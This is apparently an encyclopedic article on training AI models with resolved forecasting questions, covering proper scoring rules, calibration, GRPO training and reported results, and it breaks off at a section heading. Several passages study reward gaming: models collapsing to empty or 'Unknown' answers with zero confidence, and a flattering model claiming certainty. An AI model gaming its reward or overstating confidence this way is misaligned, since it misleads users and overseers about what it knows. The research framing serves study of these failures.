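# Resolved forecasting questions as ground truth for training honest and calibrated AI models

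## What is a resolved forecasting question, and why train a model on it?

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with written rules for deciding the answer. When the event happens, or a deadline passes without it, someone applies the rules and records the outcome, and the question is then resolved. Since at least 2022, researchers have used resolved questions to test language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), and more recently to train them. In training, the model states a probability for each event, and the training process rewards it according to what happened. The aim is a model whose stated probabilities readers can take at face value, about the future and perhaps about other matters on which the model is unsure.

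### One question, from writing to outcome

A typical example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the global average temperature anomaly for June 2026 be* (2026). The initiative was a volunteer forecasting platform run by RAND, an American research organisation, and it opened this question on 29 January 2026. The anomaly is the difference between the month's global mean temperature and the average for 1951 to 1980. Forecasters had to divide their probability among four brackets: below 1.00°C, from 1.00 to 1.15°C, from 1.15 to 1.30°C, and 1.30°C or more. RAND gave them background that included the anomalies for June 2023 (about 1.16°C) and June 2024 (about 1.26°C), and a warning that a cooling La Niña might persist into early 2026.

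The question also had resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the answer. RAND would use the monthly figures from GISTEMP, a NASA temperature analysis. If NASA changed its methods before publishing the June figure, RAND would go by the method in effect at publication.

Seventeen people made 112 forecasts before the question closed on 1 July. Their final combined forecast put 60% on the bracket from 1.00 to 1.15°C and 33% on the one above it. RAND resolved the question to the higher bracket on 27 July. This does not make 33% a bad forecast, since events with a one-in-three chance do happen about a third of the time. A single outcome is very little evidence about whether a probability was right, so we need a large collection of outcomes to tell whether a forecaster's 33% is usually too low.

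A forecasting question needs to name its data source because sources can disagree, as they did about July 2026. *Assessing the Global Temperature and Precipitation in July 2026* (2026), from the US government's environmental data centre, NCEI, ranked the month as tied with July 2024 for the warmest July on record. Copernicus, the EU's earth-monitoring programme, ranked it as tied for second, 0.05°C behind July 2023, according to Argus Media's *July was joint second-warmest on record* (2026). A question that asked only whether July would be the warmest on record would have had two defensible answers, and people could also have disagreed about whether a tie counted. The forecasting site Metaculus had avoided the conflict between sources by asking "Will Copernicus report July 2026 as the warmest July on record?" In June its forecasters gave this a 55% probability. Copernicus's figures imply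 that the answer is No.

Many questions can only be answered Yes or No, and even these need detailed rules for what counts as each. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, asked whether the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi would announce before 2026 that she was not seeking reelection that year. The question would have closed No if she had died or become incapacitated without announcing anything herself. The crowd put the probability of Yes at 52%, and the question closed Yes on 6 November 2025. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would strike Iran before August 2025. Intercepting Iranian missiles or supplying weapons that Israel then used would not count as a strike. The crowd put the probability of a strike at 92%, and the strike happened.

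Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, give the general form. A query fixes the event, the resolution criterion and a resolution date τ. At some earlier time *t* the forecaster holds a set of information I, all of it available before *t*, and reports

P(Z = 1 | I), with *t* < τ,

where Z is 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No. For a question with several brackets the forecaster reports a probability for each. Much depends on the requirement that I contain nothing from after *t*. When later information does reach the model, through the text it trained on, its search results or the wording of the question, the result is temporal leakage, and the "forecast" may be partly a recollection.

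### Calibration, accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

People use these four words loosely for one virtue, and a model can have some of them without the others.

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to outcomes. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives many claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them prove true. A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. For example, exactly one bracket comes true in a four-bracket temperature question, so a forecaster who put 25% on every bracket of every such question would be perfectly calibrated but would never indicate which bracket was more likely. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the goal as forecasts that are as sharp as possible, meaning concentrated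 on few outcomes, while remaining calibrated.

An assertion is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes and how confident the speaker is. Suppose two models each assign a 35% probability to the June 2026 anomaly reaching 1.15°C (which is what the RAND crowd's figures add up to). One answers that it will probably stay below 1.15°C, and gives that a 65% chance. The other answers that it will certainly reach 1.15°C, because the user is hoping for a dramatic number. Only the first answer is honest, since it reports the probability the model actually assigns. But the anomaly did reach 1.15°C, so the first answer was false and the second was true, and the second also got the better Brier score (0 against about 0.42).

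Neither answer alone shows whether the model that gave it is well calibrated. If the careful model's 65% claims come true only 40% of the time, it is honest but badly calibrated, because it faithfully reports a confidence that is too high. The flatterer's habit shows up over many questions, because events it calls certain keep failing to happen. Training can therefore use a suitable score, added up over enough outcomes, to penalize a model for stating confidence it does not have.

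### Why use outcomes as labels

Developers commonly train models on human ratings: people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works well enough for many purposes, but it is a poor way to teach confidence. A rater who holds a false belief will mark down an answer that casts doubt on it, and one who likes decisive answers will mark down "about 60%" even when that is the best estimate anyone could give. The model therefore learns the degree of confidence that pleases people, which may not be the degree the evidence supports.

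One remedy is to grade the model on questions with known answers, such as trivia or exam questions. The grades then don't depend on a rater's preferences, but the answers may well be in the model's training data. A model that gives the right answer with 99% confidence may be remembering it, so training on these questions teaches it little about how confident to be when it must weigh evidence instead of recalling an answer.

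A rater's opinion cannot change the outcome of a forecasting question, and a model cannot have memorised an outcome that came after its training data ended. For example, nobody's opinion could change NASA's figure for June, and a model whose training data ended in May 2026 cannot have been trained on it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says there is no risk that a model has trained on the answers to ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, where nobody knows the outcomes yet.

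Training differs slightly from testing because it cannot compute a reward until the outcome exists. So that the model has not already seen the outcome, the question has to resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff, the stated end date of its training data. A question can therefore become unsuitable for models with later cutoffs. The June temperature question is usable for a model with a cutoff in May 2026 but suspect for one with a cutoff that December.

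One way to avoid the problem is to train live, on questions that are still open when the model answers them. The system in *FutureWorld* (2026) collects a batch of questions at 8 p.m. each day, all due to resolve the next day, and records the model's predictions. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, it looks up the answers, discards any question whose answer it cannot find, computes the rewards and updates the model. The more common approach, used in *Future-as-Label* (2026), is to take events from the recent past and restrict the model to information available before they happened. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a version in which the model also searches the web during training, with filters meant to remove anything published after each question's cutoff.

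All three use an outcome reward, which is computed from how the event turned out rather than from anyone's judgment of the reasoning. This helps because plausible reasoning gets no reward by itself, but it also means that a model that reaches a good number for a bad reason gets the same reward as one that understood the situation. People are still involved, since someone has to choose the questions, write the resolution criteria and decide whether they were met.

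### Where the questions come from

Most of the older data comes from two kinds of forecasting platforms. On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a share serves as the crowd's probability. On a tournament site, people state probabilities directly, and the site combines them and scores each forecaster.

| Platform | Kind | Source of the crowd probability | What else it records |
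|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Market, real money | Share price | Rules, trades, volume, end date, outcome |
| Kalshi | Market, real money, under US regulation | Contract price | Rules, trades, closing date, outcome |
| Manifold | Market, play money | Market price | Question text, trades, closing date, outcome |
| Metaculus | Tournament site | Combined member forecasts | Criteria, dates, number of forecasters, outcome |
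| Good Judgment Open | Tournament site | Combined member forecasts | Criteria, number of forecasters and forecasts, closing date, outcome |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Tournament site, now closed | Combined member forecasts, one figure per day | Criteria, opening, closing and resolution dates, outcome |

A training example needs the question's text and resolution criteria, its dates and its outcome. The crowd probability is optional. Researchers can compare a model's forecasts with it, but a model that sees it may earn its reward by repeating it and learn very little about judging evidence. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a commentary from the company behind Good Judgment Open, notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

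The quality of a crowd probability also depends on the crowd, which can be very small. Struct, a site that displays market data, listed one Polymarket bracket on the July 2026 temperature with three traders and a total volume of $93. Platforms with many forecasters are instead short of questions. Over seven seasons, the RAND Forecasting Initiative gathered 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people and ended with 298 scored questions. That is a good number for studying forecasters but very few for training a model. Because questions are scarce, some researchers now have language models write them from news reports, as in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). The model answers these free-form questions with a name or short phrase and a probability.

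### From Autocast to the present

The use of such questions with language models goes back to Autocast, a dataset that Zou and colleagues published in 2022. It pairs questions from forecasting tournaments with news articles sorted by date, so that researchers can give a model only the news published by a chosen day. The models of the time did far worse than people. Halawi and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched for relevant news before forecasting, and Xu and colleagues credit this line of work with approaching human accuracy on selected sets of questions. Halawi and colleagues also trained a model on written reasoning that had led to better Brier scores than the crowd's. They used outcomes to select which reasoning the model would imitate, while the newer work uses outcomes to set the reward directly.

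AI forecasters have since become roughly as accurate as very good human ones. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) still put superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, modestly ahead of the best models on ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. However, the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and relies on extrapolation for the comparison. Good Judgment, which has a stake because it sells superforecasters' work, adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The site Metaculus avoids the outdated baseline by having professionals make new forecasts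 each season in its FutureEval tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The margin had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still finished above every individual bot. The two comparisons have different weaknesses, but both suggest rough parity, at least on ordinary questions about whether something will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that nobody has yet shown the same for conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chances of another.

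Good forecasts from these systems do not settle whether resolved questions are good training data. Many of the leading entries combine several models with elaborate search, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) finds that they are still sometimes too confident in their own reasoning. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build them. The case for training on resolved questions depends on two claims. The first is that the questions are sound supervision for forecasts, despite any leaks, imbalances and errors they contain in practice. The second is that what a model learns from them applies beyond forecasting, so that a model trained to say 60% about an election also says 60% when it is equally unsure of a diagnosis, a date or its own work.

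## Does scoring a forecast against its outcome reward honest probabilities?

Scoring a forecast against its outcome rewards honest probabilities, on average, if the score is proper. Under a proper score, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect the best result by saying 70%. The score is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected result. Brier, who proposed his score in 1950, remarked that forecasters could not "game" it, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021). The proof is short and helps show which changes to the score would make it improper.

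### Why the Brier score favours the true probability

Suppose an event has probability p and the model reports q. For a real event, we can think of p as the share that come out Yes among all the cases that look the same to the model, given what it knows. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't happen and the score is q². The expected loss is therefore

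p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on the report, so even a perfect forecaster incurs it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for reporting something other than p, and it is zero only when q = p. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

For example, if p = 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, while a report of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.25, the same as a report of 0.5. The event happens 70% of the time, and then the report of 0.9 has a lower loss than the honest one, 0.01 compared with 0.09. But in the other 30% of cases its loss is 0.81 compared with 0.49, which more than cancels the gains.

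The same arithmetic applies to the flattering model in the June 2026 temperature example, which claimed certainty about an outcome with a 35% probability. Over many such questions, its average loss would be about 0.65, compared with about 0.23 for a model that reported 35%.

### The logarithmic score and plain accuracy

The logarithmic score is the other common strictly proper score. Its loss is −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't. The table for an event with p = 0.7 compares the logarithmic score with the Brier score and with the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%.

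| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.246 | 0.685 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 70% |
| 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 1.389 | 70% |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | infinite | 70% |

Both losses are lowest at 0.70, but accuracy is the same in every row. An accuracy reward is therefore the same for an honest report as for an exaggerated one, so it does not keep a model from drifting towards certainty. For this reason, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) advises against using accuracy as a main measure on Yes/No questions. Some other simple scores are worse because they favour exaggeration. If the loss were the distance between report and outcome, a report of 0.7 would have an expected loss of 0.42 and a report of 1 would have 0.30.

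In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several paragraphs. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model got 63% right but nearly always stated a confidence above 90%, and its expected calibration error was 0.37. It had also been overconfident before training. When they subtracted a Brier loss from the reward, accuracy was almost the same at 62%, and the calibration error was 0.03.

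The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. Reporting 90% for an event with a 70% chance raises the expected Brier penalty about 500 times as much as reporting 1% for an event with a 0.1% chance, but it raises the expected logarithmic penalty only about 23 times as much. Training on Brier scores therefore rewards a model little for distinguishing rare events from very rare ones.

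Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips has an average loss of 0.125. A forecaster who knows only that the rare events have a 5% chance, but cuts the loss on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, has a lower, and so better, average loss of about 0.10. If the rare events are wars or epidemics, a developer may well prefer the first forecaster.

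The logarithmic score has the opposite weakness. A single confident miss can outweigh all the other forecasts. A forecast of 0% for an event that then happens receives an infinite loss, and if even a few outcomes are recorded wrongly, forecasters can score better by avoiding probabilities near 0% or 100%.

### Questions answered with a name

The event in a Yes/No question is fixed, so the model chooses only a probability. On a free-form question, such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025, it also chooses the answer. A model can then get a perfect score under the standard Brier rule by naming someone who clearly won't get the job and giving that answer a probability of 0.

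Damani and colleagues took a model they had trained for correctness and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy and measured calibration error both fell to zero.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues use a different reward in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. An answer given with confidence q earns 2q − q² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. They derive this from the multi-option Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all the options. Since the model names only one answer, they treat its probability for every other answer as 0, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They then shift the scale so that a confidence of 0 always earns 0. Damani and colleagues arrived at the same formula by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier loss.

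If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

So the best confidence to state is again p, and the expected reward for stating it is p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by naming the answer it considers most likely. Suppose it gives Yulia Svyrydenko, who got the job, a 60% chance and a rival 25%. Naming Svyrydenko with 60% confidence has an expected reward of 0.36, and naming the rival with 25% confidence has an expected reward of about 0.06.

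In one example from the training runs, the penalty for wrong answers taught the model to express more doubt, though it never found the right answer. The question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025, and the answer was India. The untrained model answered South Korea with 85% confidence and scored −0.72. Midway through training, it still answered South Korea, but with 60% confidence, and scored −0.36. Later it was wrong again, with 30% confidence, and scored −0.09.

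The drawback of this reward is that its best expected value, p², is tiny when p is small. An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, barely more than the 0 earned by answering "Unknown" with confidence 0. Chandak and colleagues therefore add another point for a correct answer, which raises the best expected reward to p + p², or 0.11 for the same guess. The bonus does not depend on the stated confidence q, so the best confidence is still p.

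| Reward | Best expected reward | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier loss only | −p(1 − p) | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| 2q − q² if right, −q² if wrong | p² | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| The same plus a point if right | p + p² | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| A point if right, confidence ignored | p | 0.10 | 0.60 |

"Unknown" with confidence 0 earns exactly 0 under all four rewards. Only under the first does it do better than an honest guess.

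Chandak and colleagues compared the last three rewards by training an 8-billion-parameter model with each on about 50,000 news questions and testing it on 207 questions from July 2025. The model trained on accuracy alone averaged below zero on the 2q − q² scale, so it would have done better to state a confidence of 0 every time. The model trained on the p² reward, which they call "Brier only" although it already includes a point for being right, was well calibrated but answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. With the bonus, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, accuracy was higher, and the Brier score was at least as good.

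Under both calibrated rewards, the best possible policy is to name the most likely answer and state its probability. The difference must therefore come from how strongly each reward favours that policy during training. Chandak and colleagues' explanation is that a gain of 0.01 is too small to keep the model exploring hard questions.

The formula suggests another reason, which they did not test. Under the Brier-only reward, a guess beats "Unknown" only if the stated confidence is less than twice the true chance of being right. A model that states 30% confidence when its chance of being right is 10% has an expected reward of −0.03, compared with 0 for "Unknown". An overconfident model therefore gains by answering "Unknown" to hard questions before it has learned to state a lower confidence. With the bonus, a guess with a 10% chance of being right still beats "Unknown" up to a stated confidence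 of about 43%.

Not every proper score can replace the Brier loss in such a reward. Damani and colleagues proved that the combination favours the most likely answer only if, at any given confidence, the loss for being right exceeds the loss for being wrong by no more than the point for correctness. The Brier score meets this condition because the difference never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic score does not, because the loss for a right answer, −log q, grows without limit as the confidence q approaches 0. With one point for a right answer and a logarithmic loss, an honest guess earns a higher average reward than a deliberately worthless answer only when its chance of being right is above about 65%.

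In a toy task, a model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. Trained with the logarithmic loss, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time. Trained with the Brier loss, it was right 34% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. The logarithmic loss does not always lead a model to exploit this loophole, though. On HotpotQA, the model trained with it did not collapse and was only slightly worse than the Brier-trained model, with 59.5% accuracy against 62.1%.

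### What calibration leaves out

Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, even on Yes/No questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope, and ask "Will Cardinal X become Pope?" about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred is elected, but doesn't tell us who is more likely to win. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. These forecasts are much more useful, even though they are less well calibrated, since events given 10% happened 20% of the time and events given 0.5% never happened.

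The Brier score ranks the two correctly. In 1973 Murphy showed why, by splitting the score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a simple way to read them. Group the forecasts by stated probability, and let P be the probability stated in a group, f the share of that group's events that happened, and b the base rate over all the questions. Then

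Brier score = average of (f − P)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b),

where each average counts every group in proportion to its size. The first part is the calibration error, which Murphy called reliability. It is the improvement we would get by replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group. The second is discrimination, which Murphy called resolution, and it measures how well the forecasts separate likelier events from less likely ones. The last part depends only on the questions.

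For the cardinals, the parts come to the following, added up over all 100 questions.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty of the questions | Total Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Five front-runners | 0.052 | 0.190 | 0.990 | 0.852 |

The second forecaster loses 0.052 through imperfect calibration and gains 0.190 through discrimination. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), forecasts are useful if they gain more from discrimination than they lose through miscalibration. Some of this miscalibration may be due to chance, since we are looking at only one conclave. If one of the five front-runners wins in half of all conclaves, a forecast of 10% for each is exactly right, but a single conclave can't show this.

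Discrimination alone would be no better as a reward. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that forecasts that are always exactly wrong have the highest possible discrimination, because they perfectly separate the events that happen from those that don't, but with the labels swapped. The Brier score must include both calibration and discrimination to reward good forecasts.

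### Scoring rules that look proper but are not

A strictly proper score can stop being proper when someone turns it into a prize, a ranking or a weighted average. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes several cases of this on sites for human forecasters.

The most surprising concerns the way Good Judgment Open averaged Brier scores over time. Suppose a question is due to stay open for a year. There is a 10% chance that the event happens after two weeks, which closes the question, and otherwise it never happens. If the event happens, the early forecasts make up the whole average. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. An early forecast of x then has an expected loss of

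0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x²,

plus the loss on later forecasts, and this is lowest at x ≈ 0.74. A forecaster who believes 10% does best by saying 74%. Dividing by the full planned length of the question, however early it closes, makes the score proper again. A developer who trains a model on repeated forecasts of the same question would need to take the same care.

Letting forecasters choose their questions causes a different problem, because they can protect their scores by skipping uncertain ones. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 can expect to worsen that average by answering any question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. The model that answers "Unknown" to hard questions is in a somewhat similar position.

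Prizes for the top places encourage forecasters to distort their probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five numerical questions in which one of 31 players knew the true probability distribution behind every answer. This player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five forecasts. In another simulation, with ten Yes/No questions, some skilled players moved their forecast on the question closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five more often than any other group, and the honest skilled players did so least often. Distortion lowers a player's average score but makes the score more variable, and only unusually high scores win prizes. The advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows.

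Adding questions helps much less when many outcomes depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that must forecast American politics in 2025 from September 2024, before the presidential election. An honest system averages its forecasts over both possible winners, but a system that assumes one winner has about an even chance of looking very accurate across all the questions.

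In one example, a hidden fair coin decides whether every flip in a series has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. Before seeing any flips, one gambler forecasts 2/3 for every flip, another forecasts 1/3, and an honest forecaster says 1/2. Under a logarithmic score where higher is better, the gambler who guessed the hidden coin correctly averages −0.64 per flip, the other gambler −0.87, and the honest forecaster −0.69. The honest forecaster has the best expected score, because each gambler averages about −0.75 over both cases. But in a long series, one of the gamblers almost always beats the honest forecaster.

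Rewarding a model for its average score therefore gives it no reason to gamble, but training many models and keeping whichever tops a leaderboard may select for lucky overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current AI forecasters gamble in this way. They suggest testing on several separate periods so that no single election or pandemic determines the ranking.

### From the best report to a trained model

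Proper scores reward honest probabilities in expectation, but training uses outcomes that have already happened. The average score comes close to the expected one when there are many mostly unrelated outcomes, but not when they all depend on one election. In the coin example, if the hidden coin happened to favour heads, a model trained on flips from a single series would earn the highest reward by always saying 2/3. It would have learned that one coin's bias and would be overconfident about the next series. Many questions from the same few months may thus contain less independent evidence than they appear to.

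The result also identifies the best report but does not guarantee that a model will learn to give it. Damani and colleagues trained three different starting models with the same reward on the same HotpotQA data. All three had the same incentive to reach zero calibration error, but they ended with errors of 0.03, 0.09 and 0.23. How close a model gets to zero depends on the starting model and on the training method, which can introduce distortions of its own.

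The incentive applies only to the probabilities that are scored. A model could give the best possible probability on every training question and still exaggerate in its written explanation, or on subjects where nobody checks the outcome, without changing its reward. In the mathematics, p is the probability that the available information supports. Whether a model's stated probability matches what the model in some sense believes is a separate question.

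## How are models trained on outcomes, and how much do they improve?

Developers train models on outcomes by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. Most work on forecasting uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems, or a close variant. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO compares the answers with one another.

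### One training step

*Forecasting with RL*, a worked example from Thinking Machines, a company that provides training infrastructure, includes a question about a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid in July 2025. The prompt contains the name of the event, the outcome to forecast (a Real Madrid win), summaries of six articles, the resolution criteria and the market's closing time, but not the market price or the actual result. It instructs the model to use only information available up to 8 July, the day before the match, and to reply with a single probability.

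The model answers this question 32 times, and the answers differ because it generates text partly at random. For simplicity, suppose it gives only four answers: 20%, 30%, 35% and 55%. Real Madrid did not win. The reward for each answer is 1 minus its Brier score.

| Forecast | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.960 | +0.099 |
| 30% | 0.910 | +0.049 |
| 35% | 0.878 | +0.016 |
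| 55% | 0.698 | −0.164 |

Researchers call the last column the advantage. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely. A larger advantage leads to a larger change. In the Thinking Machines example, each step covers 512 forecasts across 16 questions, and the full run has 128 steps.

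Every word of a response receives the same advantage, including any reasoning before the final number. If the model reached 20% because it had confused the two clubs, that confusion would become more likely too. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a model against a single outcome can teach it to rationalise outcomes. Bad reasoning tends to become less likely only over many questions, because it repeatedly produces worse forecasts.

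Training also needs many questions because luck affects every step. If Real Madrid had won, the 55% forecast would have gained the most, even if 25% was the best estimate anyone could have made. Suppose the right probability for some event is 70%, and we want training to favor a forecast of 70% over one of 60%. The 70% forecast scores 0.07 better if the event happens and 0.13 worse if it doesn't, so it is better by only 0.01 on average. It would take about 340 unrelated questions of this kind for the average difference to be two standard errors above zero.

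### A small model against o1 and the market

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned in writing before answering. They collected 10,000 Yes/No questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random forecast date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They then added 100,000 questions that another language model had written from news articles. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because on repeated passes it "learns the future".

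The test consisted of 1,265 Polymarket questions, such as whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on 19 February. Every forecast date fell after the last training question had resolved. The comparison included o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of late 2024, and the Polymarket price at the time of each forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
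| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax and modified GRPO are two variants of the training step. Unlike standard GRPO, neither divides the advantages by their spread. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. It also made a small model at least as accurate as a much larger one, and better calibrated. The lead in accuracy was narrow, and it was statistically significant when seven ReMax forecasts were combined but not for modified GRPO. Combining forecasts usually helps any model.

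Most of the gain seems to have come from the real questions. Trained on the 10,000 Polymarket questions alone, the ReMax model reached a Brier score of 0.199 and a calibration error of 0.067. Adding the 100,000 generated questions and combining forecasts lowered the Brier score by only another 0.009.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading one share on every test question, buying if the model's probability was above the market price and selling if it was below. They allowed one cent per trade for costs. The ReMax forecasts made $52 on stakes of $433, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster with a worse Brier score than the market can still make money, because its forecasts may contain information that the price lacks. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market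 was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. The original model also made a profit, so profit alone doesn't show that training worked.

### Why forecasts drifted to 0% and 100%

When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO, it made too many extreme forecasts. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it wrote that the chance was "almost zero" and answered 0.000. In another case it wrote that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something".

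The cause is that standard GRPO, after subtracting the group's average reward, also divides by the group's standard deviation, so that the advantages have the same spread for every question. This is reasonable in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. If the model solves a hard problem once in 32 attempts, the division gives that success a large weight. In forecasting, however, a proper score discourages overconfidence by heavily penalizing rare confident misses, and the division removes the information about the size of a miss.

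Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The table gives the advantage of the 100% forecast under the Brier score.

| | Event happens (90% of cases) | Event doesn't happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

Without the division, the 100% forecast usually gains a little but occasionally loses a lot, so it does slightly worse on average, as it should. With the division, a win counts as much as a loss, so training favours the forecast that is more often closer to the outcome. In a group of two, that is the higher forecast whenever the event is more likely than not. The reward then works almost like plain accuracy and pushes forecasts towards certainty in the same way.

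In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) analyzed the effect of this division in larger groups. Let σ₁ be the typical spread of rewards within a group when the event happens, and σ₀ the spread when it doesn't. The division multiplies training updates by about 1/σ₁ when the event happens and about 1/σ₀ when it doesn't. If most forecasts are near 90%, their rewards vary less when the event happens, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁. The division therefore gives less weight to the updates that would make the model less confident.

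We can use this to find where the training pushes. If a large group of forecasts lies close to q and the true probability is p, the update favours a probability p̃ that satisfies

p̃/(1 − p̃) = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q).

Training pushes the model towards odds equal to the true odds multiplied by the odds it currently gives. If the model correctly gives a probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1), the target is 81 to 1, or 98.8%. Once the model gets there, the target moves to 729 to 1, or 99.9%. This continues until the model reaches the highest probability it can give, or the lowest if the event is less likely than not. The only exception is an event with a probability of exactly 50%, where there is no push.

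Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own fixed rate of Yes answers. Standard GRPO drove every forecast to the minimum or maximum available, with a calibration error of 0.239. Without the division, the error was 0.002. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on results from real experiments to predict whether disabling a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Removing the division barely changed accuracy in either case, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the fault.

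The distortion is less predictable when a question has more than two possible answers. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the division can then make the probabilities too extreme, flatten them, or move probability from one answer to another, depending on how the rewards vary. In the paper's experiments, the probabilities got worse, with little change in how often the top answer was right.

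When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of forecasts in the two extreme ranges fell from 39.3% to 7.9%. The lower share isn't necessarily better, since many Polymarket questions have near-certain answers. The forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are a clearer sign of a fault. But under the modified method, some responses switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or broke off into gibberish.

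For the run with 110,000 questions, the researchers therefore added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign-language text and missing explanations. In that run, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. Such penalties don't change which probability is best to report, as long as they don't depend on the probability itself. However, a small part of the reward then came from a judgment of the text instead of the outcome.

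### Larger models and better evidence

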